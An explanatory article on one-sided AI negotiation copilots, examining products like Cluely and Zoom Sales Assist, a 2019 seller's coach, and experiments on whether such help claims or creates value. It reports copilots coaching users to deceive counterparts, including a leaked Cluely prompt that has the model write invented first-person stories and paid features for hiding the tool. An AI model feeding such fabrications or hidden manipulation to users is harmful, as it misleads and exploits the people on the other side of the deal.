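# One-sided AI assistance in live negotiations: when help becomes manipulation

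## What one-sided live assistance is

A negotiation copilot is an AI system that follows a live conversation and privately suggests to one party what to say or do next. Suppose a small accountancy firm needs scheduling software, and its office manager is discussing the price of a year's licence with a salesperson on a video call. The manager mentions that another vendor has quoted $11,000. A few seconds later, a message on the salesperson's screen suggests asking when the firm's current contract ends. The salesperson asks, and the manager says it ends on Friday. A second message then says that the firm is short of time and suggests offering to start on Thursday. The manager can't see these messages, so the salesperson just seems to be listening well.

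The salesperson is the copilot's user, the party who receives its suggestions. The manager is the counterpart, the other party, who has no copilot. This is called one-sided assistance, whether or not the counterpart knows about the copilot. The user doesn't have to be the seller. An employee asking for a raise could use a copilot, as could someone buying a used car from a stranger or a purchasing department renewing a supplier's contract.

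When someone negotiates with a copilot, the person still does the talking. INSEAD Knowledge distinguishes this from semi-automated negotiation, in which an AI agent closes the deal after a final check with a human, and from full automation, in which the agent closes it without that check. A copilot's user can ignore every suggestion, and any offer or lie is still made by the user.

### The bargaining terms

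A party's best alternative to a deal is the best option it has if the talks fail. This alternative determines the party's reservation price, which is the worst price it would accept before walking away. In the example, the manager's best alternative is the rival quote of $11,000. But the rival cannot start until a week after Friday, and the manager estimates that a week without the software would cost the firm $1,000, so the manager's reservation price is $12,000. The salesperson can take one more customer this month, and somebody else is ready to pay $9,000 for the place, so the salesperson's reservation price is $9,000.

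Any price between $9,000 and $12,000 leaves both of them better off than no deal. That range is the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is what it gains compared with having no deal. At a price of $11,000, the seller's surplus is $2,000 and the buyer's is $1,000. The joint surplus is $3,000 at any price in the zone, so haggling over price alone only moves money from one side to the other. Other terms can increase the joint surplus. If a two-year contract would save the seller $600 and cost the buyer $200 in lost flexibility, agreeing to one adds $400, which the two can then bargain over.

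Neither side knows the other's reservation price, so opening figures matter. Anchoring is the tendency of an opening figure to pull later ones towards it. Say the salesperson opens at $14,000, the manager answers with $9,500, and they split the difference at $11,750. The buyer keeps $250 of the surplus. With the same software and the same alternatives, if the manager had opened at $8,000 and the salesperson had answered with $12,000, they would have split the difference at $10,000, and the buyer would have kept $2,000.

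Before the question about the contract led the manager to mention Friday, the salesperson could reasonably have taken the rival's $11,000 quote as the most the firm would pay. Afterwards, a price close to $12,000 looked possible. The well-timed question was worth up to $1,000 to the user, all of it from the counterpart's share.

### Help before, during and after the conversation

Much AI help with negotiation happens outside the live conversation. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) tested Trucey, a prototype that helps employees rehearse a talk with their boss, for instance about time off. Trucey first profiles the boss, predicting how they communicate and are likely to react under pressure, and then plays the part. Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* describes ACE, a system that bargains with a student and then gives feedback. At Northwestern University's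 business school, students can negotiate against Argus, an AI agent that Leigh Thompson built for a course there. Thompson told the Kellogg School of Management (2026) that negotiators now arrive at the table with AI as "a silent partner", many of them without knowing it.

Even thorough preparation can be out of date within the first minute of a conversation. An employee who has rehearsed has only predicted what the boss will say, and must notice without help when the boss says something else. Live assistance responds to what the boss has just said. If the boss mentions Friday, the assistant can use that in its next suggestion before the boss has had a chance to think about what the remark revealed. Help after the conversation can use the same remark, but only for the next meeting.

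Live help can also go unnoticed. The clearest example is an experiment in *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) with an assistant that listens through a headset and whispers one to three words, unprompted, when it estimates that the wearer needs them. Fifteen people spent a few minutes reading about a topic or a fictional person and then answered questions about it in conversation. They got 37.0% of the answers right without help, 86.7% with the whispers, and 88.9% when they could consult the AI model GPT-4o on a web page. With the web page, they took 13.4 seconds on average to start answering, a delay the other person would notice. They took 4.9 seconds with the whispers and 3.3 seconds without help.

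This test measured recall, where there is a right answer that two words can convey, and bargaining is seldom like that. Every participant did the unaided round first, so practice may explain a little of the gain. The timing result is more revealing here. An extra second and a half can pass for thinking, and it gives the speaker very little time to judge whether a suggestion is fair before saying it aloud.

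### The products

One-sided live assistance predates the current generation of language models. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019) describes a coach for simulated online bargaining that read the dialogue between a buyer and a seller and advised only the seller. At each turn, it suggested a strategy, such as proposing a price, and a choice of wording, such as using hedge words.

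Companies have sold something similar to sales teams for several years. In July 2026 Zoom (2026) made its version, Sales Assist, generally available. During a live call it shows the seller material on competitors, replies to objections and questions to ask the customer. One companion product helps the seller rehearse before the call, and another answers questions about the call afterwards. Plans start at $66 per user per month, and a $99.99 plan includes unlimited use of Sales Assist. *Live AI Coach*, an app listed in Zoom's marketplace, sends the user private messages during a meeting, and its listed uses include "tough negotiations". However, *Zoom's New AI Tool Listens in and Coaches Sales Teams*, published by the trade publication CXM, says that plenty of sellers have ignored on-screen prompts once the pressure of a real negotiation began. The article gives no figures, but the claim is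 plausible because it is hard to read and listen at once.

Cluely, launched in April 2025 with the slogan "cheat on everything", brought the idea to a wider public and made concealment its selling point. Its co-founder Chungin "Roy" Lee had earlier built a tool that helped software engineers cheat in job interviews, and Columbia University suspended him for it. *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* (Morris, 2025) reported that Cluely read the user's screen, listened to the audio and put answers in a window that the other party could not see. The company named sales calls among its uses. In the launch video, an overlay feeds Lee facts about his date's interests and coaches him on how to talk to her, according to 404 Media's *The Man Who Wants AI to Help You Cheat on Everything*. Lee later said that dates were not a real use case. The first version also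 fell short of the video, and journalists who tried it waited between 5 and 90 seconds for a suggestion.

The company has since come to look more like its competitors. Cluely's guide for business customers offers help with sales objections during calls, a research brief on the person the user is about to meet, and a list of missed opportunities afterwards. It still sells concealment, but as part of a more expensive plan. Toolradar's *Cluely* (2026), a software directory's listing, recorded the company's prices on 18 November 2026 as $19.99 a month for the Pro plan and $149.99 for "Pro + Undetectability", which hides the window from screen-sharing software. Even on the cheaper plan, Cluely never joins the call as a participant, so a counterpart would normally have nothing to notice unless the user shared a screen. The two plans offer much the same help, so the extra $130 a month mainly pays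 for hiding Cluely during screen sharing.

In face-to-face conversations, the suggestions have to reach the user's eye or ear. Even Realities sells glasses, the G2, that follow the conversation and display "AI Cues" only the wearer can see. These include explanations, background on people, suggested answers and recommended actions. The wearer can load notes beforehand to give the cues more context. The glasses have no camera or speakers, and Even Realities advertises them for moments "when discretion is key". The cues vary in quality. One customer, whose comment the company reproduces, was shown a fact-check that humans cannot turn into dinosaurs while chatting with friends about a son who wanted to dress up as one.

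Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses have a teleprompter, which Meta describes as a way to read text "discreetly" while keeping eye contact. PetaPixel's *Meta Adds Teleprompter to Ray-Ban Display Glasses, Pauses International Rollout* (2026) noted that the people the wearer addresses will not know it is on. The wearer writes the text in advance and it does not respond to the counterpart, so by the definition used here the teleprompter is a set of hidden notes, not a copilot.

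Earbuds may be an easier way to deliver live assistance than smart glasses. *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* (Loeffler, September 2026) argues that camera glasses carry a stigma that earbuds escaped long ago. Bars, clubs and whole court systems have banned smart glasses, while few people notice an earbud. Chen and colleagues assumed that everyone in the conversation had consented, and suggested that a visible headset could signal that an assistant was present. Earbuds weaken that safeguard because people mostly wear them for music, so seeing one gives the counterpart little reason to suspect an assistant.

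Some assistants, by contrast, are visible to everyone in the meeting. *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* (Lacsina, November 2026) reports on Claude Meetings, which joins video calls and turns the discussion into plans and task lists. HWSW's *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026) describes it as a virtual participant in the meeting. It is a productivity tool rather than a bargaining coach, but it shows that software can follow a conversation without being hidden from one side.

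### Four things that "asymmetric" can mean

Someone who complains that one-sided assistance is asymmetric could be objecting to the user's greater skill, to what the user knows about the counterpart, to the concealment, or to the tactics the copilot suggests. In practice, one of these can be present without the others, and an argument about one often fails for the others.

Skill is whatever would help the user against any counterpart. A copilot that reminds the salesperson to ask a question before offering a discount, or works out the cost of a two-year term, substitutes for training and experience. The sales playbooks in Zoom's *ZRA User Experience*, which show the seller standard sales methods during a call, mostly provide this kind of help. Negotiators have always differed in skill, and few people think a counterpart has wronged them by taking a course. The help may even narrow the gap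 in skill, as when a new employee uses it against a personnel director who negotiates salaries every week.

Information about the counterpart is useful only against that person. Cluely's research briefs and the background notes on the G2 glasses supply it. Zoom's software also lets sellers track a client's sentiment across conversations, and other systems try to infer feelings or intentions from a voice or a face, though their reliability needs separate examination. In the example, this information was worth up to $1,000. Whether using it is acceptable seems to depend largely on where it came from. The manager gave the contract date in answer to a plain question, and a buyer who looks up a vendor's published prices is doing nothing unusual. But a system that guesses from a tremor in the manager's voice that the manager is anxious is using information the manager never chose to share.

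Concealment concerns what the counterpart knows about the help. It limits the counterpart's options, even if the suggestions stay the same. A manager who knew about the copilot could say less about deadlines, bring a copilot too, or ask to continue by email. Irtaza Shahid, a researcher at the audio company Hearvana, described to Loeffler a "privacy asymmetry" in which the wearer of smart glasses knows about the device and the people nearby may not. Hearvana has an interest in glasses looking worse than earbuds, but the description also applies to an earbud if an assistant is listening through it.

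The tactic is what the suggestion tells the user to do. In the Friday deadline example, the copilot could suggest offering a Thursday start, which solves the manager's problem and wins the sale, or falsely announcing that the discount expires tonight. The user's skill, the information and the concealment are the same in both cases, but only the false announcement is exploitative coaching, meaning suggestions whose expected benefit to the user depends on deceiving the counterpart or using a weakness in the counterpart's judgement. Product descriptions rarely make clear which kind of suggestion a customer is buying. Cluely's *Customize Sales Prompt* promises "buying signals" and "data-backed rebuttals", and a rebuttal may be a fact about a rival's product or a line that makes a hesitant person feel foolish. A copilot might also advise the salesperson to let the talks run on until Thursday evening,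 when the manager will have no time left to compare offers. This case is harder to classify because nobody has lied, and whether it is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

Each remedy likewise addresses only some of these problems. Telling the counterpart about the copilot ends the concealment but does not change the tactics. Restricting what data the copilot may use limits the gap in information but does little about the gap in skill. Cluely's founders proposed another remedy in the manifesto that Morris quoted: "So, start cheating. Because when everyone does, no one is." If everyone had a copilot, the gap in skill would shrink, and perhaps the gap in information too, but a false deadline would still be false even if the person hearing it also had a copilot.

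## How a copilot turns a conversation into suggestions

The copilot in the software example has to recognize the word "Friday", attribute it to the manager, infer that the firm is short of time, and suggest a Thursday start on the salesperson's screen before the conversation moves on. Designs differ, but they all follow much the same order. The system captures the sound and often the screen, transcribes the speech, records offers and needs, estimates how far the counterpart will go, picks a tactic, words it and displays it. Each step relies on the ones before it, so a small mistake about who said "Friday" can lead to bad advice.

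### Hearing the conversation

An assistant can capture a call by joining it, as Claude Meetings does, but software that helps only one side usually runs on the user's computer. AlleyWatch's *Othello Raises $8M to Close the Gap* (2026) describes a desktop sales-coaching app that never appears as a participant in the call.

Next, the software has to work out who is speaking. The most detailed public evidence of how a product does this is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before it sees the conversation. In *Cluely System prompt*, the GitHub user cablej (2025) posted what appears to be Cluely's, though the company did not publish it. In the transcripts it describes, "me" marks the user and "them" marks the counterpart. According to the prompt, the counterpart's words are often mislabelled "me", but the user's words are never mislabelled "them". A likely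 cause is that the microphone picks up the counterpart's voice from the user's loudspeaker. The model must infer the real speaker from context and, if it is less than 70% sure, assume that the counterpart made the latest request.

That rule suits a job interview, where one side asks nearly all the questions. It works less well in bargaining, where either party might say "I could do eleven thousand". If the software attributes the manager's offer to the salesperson using it, it will treat the manager's concession as the salesperson's own.

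Numbers also cause errors, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and people drop the word "thousand". Typing doesn't prevent these errors. In one of the experimental chats discussed below, a seller wrote "1400" instead of 14,000, and the buyer cheerfully accepted. The two people cleared up the mistake in one line, but software that had already logged a deal at $1,400 would have based its advice on the wrong price.

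The record of the talks can be a separate document or just the transcript. *Towards AI-Powered Real-Time Negotiation Agent* (Žust, Grobelnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that writes a "world model" of each speaker, a summary of that person's perspective and intentions. It updates the summary after each speech, or every 30 seconds during a long one, so the advice can lag behind the conversation. The Cluely prompt gives the model the whole audio history but directs it to the end, for instance by telling it to define any company name in the last 10 to 15 words. This keeps suggestions current, but the prompt doesn't require a running list of offers, so the advice could easily miss a concession made twenty minutes earlier.

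### Estimating the counterpart's limit

The most valuable thing for the copilot to know would be the counterpart's reservation price, which the counterpart has every reason to hide. Some products search the counterpart's wording for clues. Hedy's *Quick Prompts*, a guide to a commercial meeting assistant, describes a function that sorts the counterpart's constraints into hard and soft ones. "Can't" suggests a hard limit, while "typically" or "we'd prefer" suggests some room. Another function searches for hints about the counterpart's alternatives.

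Negotiators choose such words for effect, though. In Žust and colleagues' scripted demonstration of a car sale, the buyer gives a budget of around $4,500 and then pays $5,100. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a more careful method that combines people's offers with what they say about their preferences. It assumes that they speak sincerely, and it leaves bluffing and reservation prices, the two main difficulties in a real price negotiation, to future work.

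More talk does not necessarily improve the estimate. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models bargained with a simulated counterpart whose reservation price, urgency and stance, from conciliatory to aggressive, were hidden. The models reported their beliefs about all three as they went. For every frontier model tested, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and stance was the hardest to judge.

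Even a good estimate may not help much. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities it should have inferred, but this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the best possible play. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave an AI car seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, and it did worse than without the list because it tended to accommodate the buyer. The final terms depended heavily on the first price anyone proposed. In both studies the models did the bargaining themselves. A human user might make better use of the same information, and labs have since released stronger models. But a copilot can correctly report what the counterpart wants and still give poor advice.

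### Choosing the words in time

A copilot most obviously chooses the wrong tactic when it reacts to the mood of the last message. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, and all of them captured less surplus when the counterpart's language honestly signaled its stance. Warm messages led the models to concede too much, and a copilot with the same habit would recommend a discount because the buyer was friendly.

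The wording then has to be short enough to read while someone else is talking. The Cluely prompt limits the headline to six words and each main bullet point to fifteen, and allows no more than three suggestions at once. Short suggestions leave out their reasons, so the user has little basis for judging whether the advice is sound.

A copilot has to produce suggestions quickly, which limits the models it can use. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a trading game that gave players 60 seconds per turn. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. A stronger model did slightly better in simulations, but they judged it impractical because it took over 40 seconds. Spoken conversation allows far less time than the game. Othello trains its own models for sales calls and, according to AlleyWatch, displays suggestions in under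 half a second. Its chief executive, Jared Zelman, told AlleyWatch that late, wrong or generic advice hurts the seller. Even fast advice may go unused. In the trading game, 28% of the players who could get recommendations never used one for an offer of their own.

### The 2019 seller's coach

The later steps are easiest to see in the system from *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, by Yiheng Zhou and three colleagues, because each part is simple enough to inspect. The system worked on typed chats, so it didn't need to transcribe speech. Two online workers played the buyer and seller of an item from a real Craigslist listing, and the buyer received a private target price.

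First, detectors gave each message 24 yes-or-no labels for tactics, covering moves such as proposing a price or offering free delivery and word choices such as "could" and "would". Keyword rules handled most of the labels. For five harder ones, the researchers labelled 200 chats by hand and trained classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 70% (embellishing the product) to 95% (addressing the buyer's concerns).

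Second, a neural network predicted which tactics the seller's next message would contain, given the words and tactics so far and the type of product. It learned from chats between ordinary people, so it predicted what a typical seller would do next, not necessarily what a good one would. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59 over all its predictions but only 0.40 when every tactic counted equally, so it was probably weaker on the rare tactics.

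Third, a selector kept the predicted tactics that seemed likely to raise the price. For this it needed a measure of success, and the researchers used a sale-to-list ratio:

r = (sale price − buyer's target price) / (listing price − buyer's target price)

The value of r is 0 if the item sells at the buyer's target and 1 if it sells at the listing price. The researchers labeled the top 22% of past chats successes and the bottom 22% failures, then trained a classifier to tell them apart by counting each side's tactics before and after the first price proposal. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a version that used only short word sequences. The researchers left out the middle 56% of chats, so the 83% measures how well the classifier separated very good results from very bad ones.

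The selector tested each tactic by adding one to its count and checking whether the predicted chance of success went up. Because the classifier was a weighted sum, this test kept any tactic with a positive weight at that stage of the chat. After the first price, proposing a price had the largest of the published weights (2.28), followed by side offers (1.11) and negative sentiment (0.61). Informal talk had a weight of 0.39 before the first price and −0.39 after it, so the coach encouraged sellers to be chatty at first and then firmer. The weights reflect which tactics accompanied high prices, but this correlation doesn't establish that the tactics caused them. A seller facing an eager buyer, for example, may find it easier to keep naming prices.

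Finally, the coach showed advice that the researchers had written in advance for each combination of tactics, along with an example sentence from an old chat. Sellers often copied the example almost word for word.

### What the test found

The researchers compared live coaching with no coaching and with a fixed list of tips that sellers read at the start. They analysed 300 paired chats, 100 per condition. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results, as explained below.

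| | No coaching | Static tips | Live coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean r | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Chats that ended in a deal | 66% | 51% | 83% |
| Mean r per deal, if failed chats count as 0 in the mean | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Mean r per chat, if the mean covers deals only | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Sellers with live coaching got higher prices and closed more deals, even though they made more price proposals (1.93 per chat, against 1.32 without coaching), which might be expected to drive buyers away. They nearly always softened a proposal with an addition such as a side offer or a hedge word.

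The static tips seem to have done harm. The researchers attribute this to sellers using the recommended tactics at the wrong moments, but the tips themselves may also have been at fault. One tip was to let the buyer name a price first, yet "do not propose first" has a published weight of −0.62, which by the paper's own definition goes with worse results for the seller. The researchers instead interpret the weight as support for waiting. Unless they coded that label in reverse, the tip was bad advice, and sellers who read the tips did make fewer price proposals than anyone else (1.08).

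The size of the live coach's effect is uncertain because the paper doesn't explain how a chat with no sale price enters the mean of r. If failed chats counted as 0, part of the coach's advantage comes from closing more deals, and the mean r per completed deal rises from 0.33 to 0.42. That is a gain of about 27%, compared with the 59% extra profit that the paper reports. On the same assumption, sellers with static tips got better prices than uncoached sellers when they closed a deal. If the mean covers only completed deals, the benefit per chat is larger than the reported 59%, because r roughly doubles from 0.15 to 0.29 when failed chats count as 0.

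The study's design raises other doubts. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate batches, so the workers in one batch may have differed from those in another. They also removed chats in which the seller followed the suggested tactics less than 20% of the time. That excluded only six chats, but it favours coaching, since real users are free to ignore their copilot. They removed many more chats for having four turns or fewer, which must account for most of the drop from 482 chats collected to 300 analysed, and the paper doesn't break these down by condition. The workers also didn't own or want any of the goods, so those playing buyers gave up nothing real by agreeing to a high price.

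### The truck

The paper's appendix follows one listing, a 2006 Toyota 4Runner, through all three conditions. The list price is $14,500 and the buyer's target is $8,700, so the denominator of r is $5,800.

Without coaching, the buyer opened at $7,500 and the seller asked for $11,000. The buyer raised the offer to $8,700, said that was the limit, and got the truck at that price, for an r of 0. With static tips, the seller came down to $10,000, called it the lowest possible price, and then accepted $9,000, for an r of 0.05.

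In the negotiation with live coaching, the buyer offered $8,000. The coach advised the seller to reject the offer and justify a new price from the product description, and the seller asked for $12,000. The buyer raised the offer to $9,000. The coach suggested using the word "could" and offering a free extra, so the seller lowered the price to $11,000 and included the roof rack. The buyer then offered $10,500 if the seller added a full tank of gas and a cold beer. The coach advised rejecting that too and talking about "personal experience" with the product. The seller wrote, "I always took great care of the truck", and proposed $10,750, which the buyer accepted. At that price, the final r is (10,750 − 8,700) / 5,800, or 0.35.

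That happens to match the average for live coaching. The average gain over no coaching was 0.13, which is worth $754 on this truck (0.13 × $5,800). A seller with the average uncoached r would get $9,976, and one with the average coached r would get $10,730, which is 7.6% more. The 59% is the rise in r, which is measured from the buyer's target. It isn't the rise in the seller's surplus, because r leaves out the seller's reservation price and the cost of a roof rack.

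### What the coach was built to maximise

At a given price, the seller's extra $754 is the buyer's loss, and the selector doesn't weigh that loss against the gain. It passes any tactic that raises the predicted chance of a high r, and it uses the buyer's messages only as evidence about whether the seller will succeed. Some of the advice is still good for both sides, since side offers can increase the joint surplus and more of the coached chats ended in a deal. But the selector would favour side offers just as strongly if they were worthless to buyers, as long as they were associated with high prices.

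There is no term for truth either. The seller who said they "always took great care of the truck" was an online worker who had never owned it. Within the role-play the claim isn't clearly false, because the listing mentions regular oil changes, though it also describes the truck as "driven, not babied". But the coach asked for a personal experience without any way to check that the seller had one. The buyer had already offered $10,500, so at most $250 depended on that message. The static tips went further and suggested telling a buyer that "my wife/husband won't let me go that low", even though the seller might not be married.

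Calling this a scandal would be unfair, because the system was a research prototype and its users all knew they were playing a game. But the design would work the same way in a negotiation over a real truck.

### What language models changed

Most of this machinery is now unnecessary. The prototype by Žust and colleagues has no list of tactics, hand-labelled chats or outcome classifier. The user enters a goal, the speech-recognition model Whisper transcribes the conversation, and GPT-4o summarizes each speaker and writes advice, which appears when the user presses a button. In the demonstration, a scripted car sale on video, the seller wants more than $5,000 and asks for $6,000. After the buyer mentions $4,500, the prototype recommends offering small incentives and moving little on price. When the buyer hesitates at $5,200, it recommends a slight reduction, and they settle at $5,100 with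 an oil change. A person had to mark by hand who was speaking in the video. The demonstration isn't evidence that the tool leads to better deals, because nobody compared users with and without it.

The biggest improvement is in the wording of the suggestions. The 2019 coach could show a truck seller only an old sentence about a $100 item, while a language model can write a line for the specific truck and buyer. The Cluely prompt has a section on objections in sales, negotiation and other attempts to persuade. It instructs the model to name the type of objection and then give a reply that fits the conversation. In the prompt's example, a customer says that their current vendor already does everything the product does. The sample reply is that the product "eliminates analytics delays you mentioned earlier", although the customer's only line doesn't mention any delays.

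Unlike the 2019 coach, the prompt has a rule about truth: "Never fabricate facts, features, or metrics." But other parts of the prompt undercut it. If the user is asked about a time they led a team through difficulty, the model should draw on the user's real history, but if it has none, it should write a detailed generic example. The sample answer is a first-person story about a product launch that finished two days ahead of the revised schedule. A user who reads that aloud is lying about their own past, much like the worker with the truck. The prompt treats the counterpart, "them," as a source of questions and objections and has no rule about their interests.

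Companies can add their own material, which the model must prioritize over its general knowledge. Cluely's sales template, for example, is mostly product facts and prepared answers, so the quality of the advice depends on someone keeping them up to date. The template describes the company as still under observation for ISO certification, while Cluely's guide for business customers lists it as compliant with ISO 27001. The two pages may date from different months, but a salesperson whose copilot held the wrong one would unknowingly give a customer a false answer.

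Language models also made it much harder to inspect the range of advice a copilot can give. Anyone could read the 2019 coach's 24 labels and see the published weights for its main tactics. Hedy's guide includes a function for proposing trades in which each side gives up what it values least, and another for using information the counterpart lacks, including when "They've revealed a constraint you can use to your advantage". The same model can perform both functions, and the only way to find out what it will suggest about a Friday deadline is to try it many times.

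Training a model specifically to give negotiation advice doesn't by itself add what the 2019 selector lacked. In *Negotiation Copilot*, a student project at Stanford, Cheng and Agarwal trained a small language model to advise sellers, using the same kind of Craigslist chats. They used GPT-4o's scores for how specific, concise, effective and professional each piece of advice was as the reward. This objective no longer includes the sale price, but it still leaves out the buyer's interests and honesty. Scoring professionalism might discourage rudeness, but advice to lie politely about another interested buyer could still earn full marks.

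## What one-sided help does to the deal

How a seller's copilot affects the buyer depends on where the seller's gain comes from. The copilot may leave the buyer better off even if it aims only at the seller's results, or cost the buyer money even if it is polite. Negotiation researchers distinguish claiming value, which means taking a larger share of the surplus, from creating value, which means making the surplus larger. The seller's profit alone can't show which happened.

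### One gain, two sources

Suppose that without a copilot, the salesperson and the office manager would have settled on $11,000 for the scheduling software. A copilot might detect the Friday deadline and advise the salesperson to hold firm, so that the manager pays $11,300. Or it could detect a remark about next year's plans and suggest the two-year contract at $10,700. Apart from the change in price, the two-year term saves the seller $600 and costs the buyer $200.

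| Deal | Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, no copilot | $11,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| One year, using the deadline | $11,300 | $2,300 | $700 | $3,000 |
| Two years, with a discount | $10,700 | $2,300 | $1,100 | $3,400 |
| Two years, no discount | $11,000 | $2,600 | $800 | $3,400 |

The deadline and the discounted two-year contract are each worth an extra $300 to the seller, but the deadline costs the buyer $300, while the discounted contract leaves the buyer $100 better off. The last row shows that creating value doesn't necessarily make a deal fair. If the salesperson gets the longer contract without lowering the price, the joint surplus still rises by $400, but the buyer ends up $200 worse off than without the copilot.

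Reaching a deal at all also creates value. If the talks would otherwise have collapsed, a copilot that rescues them creates the whole $3,000, even if the user takes most of it. An experiment that reports only the terms of completed deals leaves out this value.

Good trades are hard to find because each side knows only its own preferences. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, built a rental game that shows the difficulty. One issue is which utilities the rent includes, with seven options from none to all-inclusive. The tenant's favourite is worth 110 points to the tenant and 20 to the landlord, while the landlord's favourite is worth 5 to the tenant and 95 to the landlord. Compromising on the middle option gives the tenant 55 and the landlord 65, a total of 120. The option with the highest total, 135, is all utilities plus cleaning, which is worth 100 to the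 tenant and 35 to the landlord.

A sensible landlord wouldn't move from the middle option to the tenant's best one for nothing, because the landlord loses 30 points. The tenant gains 45, so the tenant can give something back on another issue, such as the length of the lease, and still come out ahead. Negotiation researchers call this kind of exchange logrolling. It requires at least two issues, and someone has to keep track of what each concession is worth.

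### When only one side has help

A computer can do that bookkeeping well. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai had 32 people play the tenant against an AI landlord, with one, three, five or seven issues to settle. In half of the conditions, tenants had a live display that used the offers so far to estimate which combinations the landlord would probably accept. Without the display, tenants did about equally well with one issue or three, but their results declined when there were more. The display prevented much of that decline, and the tenants' gains didn't reduce the landlord's share.

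This is good evidence that one-sided help can create value during the talks. It is weaker evidence about sales calls, because the landlord was a language model and Parmar and Silpasuwanchai designed every issue so that the right trade could raise the total. Negotiations mostly about price, like those in the test of the 2019 seller's coach, offer few such trades.

The most widely quoted figures on one-sided help come from *When AI Joins the Table* (2024), for which Yadvinder Rana ran simulated business deals with 120 senior executives. The buyer did 48.2% better than the seller when only the buyer could use a language model, and the seller did 40.6% better than the buyer when only the seller could.

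These percentages compare the two people in the same deal, not buyers with AI and buyers without it. A buyer who gains 48.2% more than the seller gets about 60% of the joint surplus. If unassisted pairs normally split the surplus evenly, the seller's share has fallen from 50% to about 40%. The seller would still break even if the buyer's AI increased the joint surplus by about 24%, and would gain if it increased the surplus by more. We therefore can't tell from the 48.2% alone whether the buyer's AI left the seller better or worse off.

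Rana's experiment also involved little live assistance. The executives had a two-and-a-half-hour training session on using language models in negotiation, including how to write prompts. They then had an hour to prepare, in which they could explore the other side's likely interests, rehearse objections and role-play. The negotiation lasted 35 minutes, and those with AI could consult it during a single three-minute break. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from better preparation. Some may come from the training, unless the executives without AI had a comparable session.

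The sample is small for such precise percentages. If the 120 executives each negotiated once in pairs, they produced 60 deals. An even split among four arrangements (no AI, buyer only, seller only, both) would leave 15 deals in each.

Rana also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an AI meets Negotiation Expertise podcast episode about the study, Rana described building AI workflows that prepare sales and procurement teams for meetings. In another episode, NegoAI's *How training reduces friction and improves AI adoption*, Rana described supplying companies with coaching and training along with the tools. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but Rana went far beyond what 60 simulated deals can establish by telling the first podcast's listeners it was certain that without AI support "you will gain less than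 the other party".

### When everyone can use it

When both negotiators in Rana's study had AI, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than those of pairs without it, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%. Rana theorizes that each side works through the possible trades alone beforehand and arrives with options that also suit the other side, so they need less trust to find a good deal.

Rana's accounts of the negotiations don't quite agree. According to the paper's abstract, information sharing rose by 28.7% when AI helped both sides, but on the podcast Rana said that these pairs exchanged less. Pairs with AI on both sides may have shared more on average, while those who shared the most didn't gain the most. This would fit the negative correlation Rana found between sharing and joint gains among these pairs. The theory remains plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

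Zhu and colleagues observed what people do with advice during the bargaining itself. In their trading game, 243 people in groups of three swapped coloured chips. Each colour had a different private value for each player, so a good swap could benefit both traders. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

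- an adviser, which recommended a move that the player could edit or ignore
- a coach, which commented on a move the player had already drafted
- a delegate, which made the move without the player's approval

A copilot is most like the adviser. However, the help wasn't one-sided, because all three players in a game had access to the same kind. Each player could decide on each turn whether to use it, and the others couldn't see that choice.

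In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible group surplus. Access to the delegate was associated with a rise of 8.4 percentage points over that baseline, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The coach and adviser results did not differ reliably from zero, and the delegate result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons.

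The players preferred the adviser. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser and 19% picked the delegate. One player who liked the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

Because the same model powered all three kinds of help, Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the lack of a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer edited it 29.4% of the time, and more of those edits shrank the trade than enlarged it. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept another player's offer, they kept to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

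People clearly did filter the advice, but this doesn't explain most of the difference between the adviser and the delegate. Accepted trades that began with AI help created almost the same average surplus with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Trades that players proposed by hand differed more, averaging 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games, and editing the AI's offers can't directly have made those handmade offers worse.

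Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the whole market, including for people who never used it to make an offer. These non-users did 21.6% better than players in the earlier study without AI, and slightly better than players in the same games who used the delegate. If delegates had been taking value from everyone else, the non-users should have done worse.

The 21.6% is still weak evidence that non-users benefited from other people's AI. Its p-value was 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after. The non-users had also chosen to play by hand, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have been more likely to do so. Adviser games had about as many accepted AI-assisted trades, of similar quality, yet non-users in those games did slightly worse than the earlier players. The experiment also made the tool available to everyone, whereas the counterpart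 in a sales call may not know there is one.

### Knowing more and gaining less

A copilot needs to know what the counterpart wants, both to create value and to claim it. But when language models have bargained on their own, having more information has often helped the other side rather than the model that had it.

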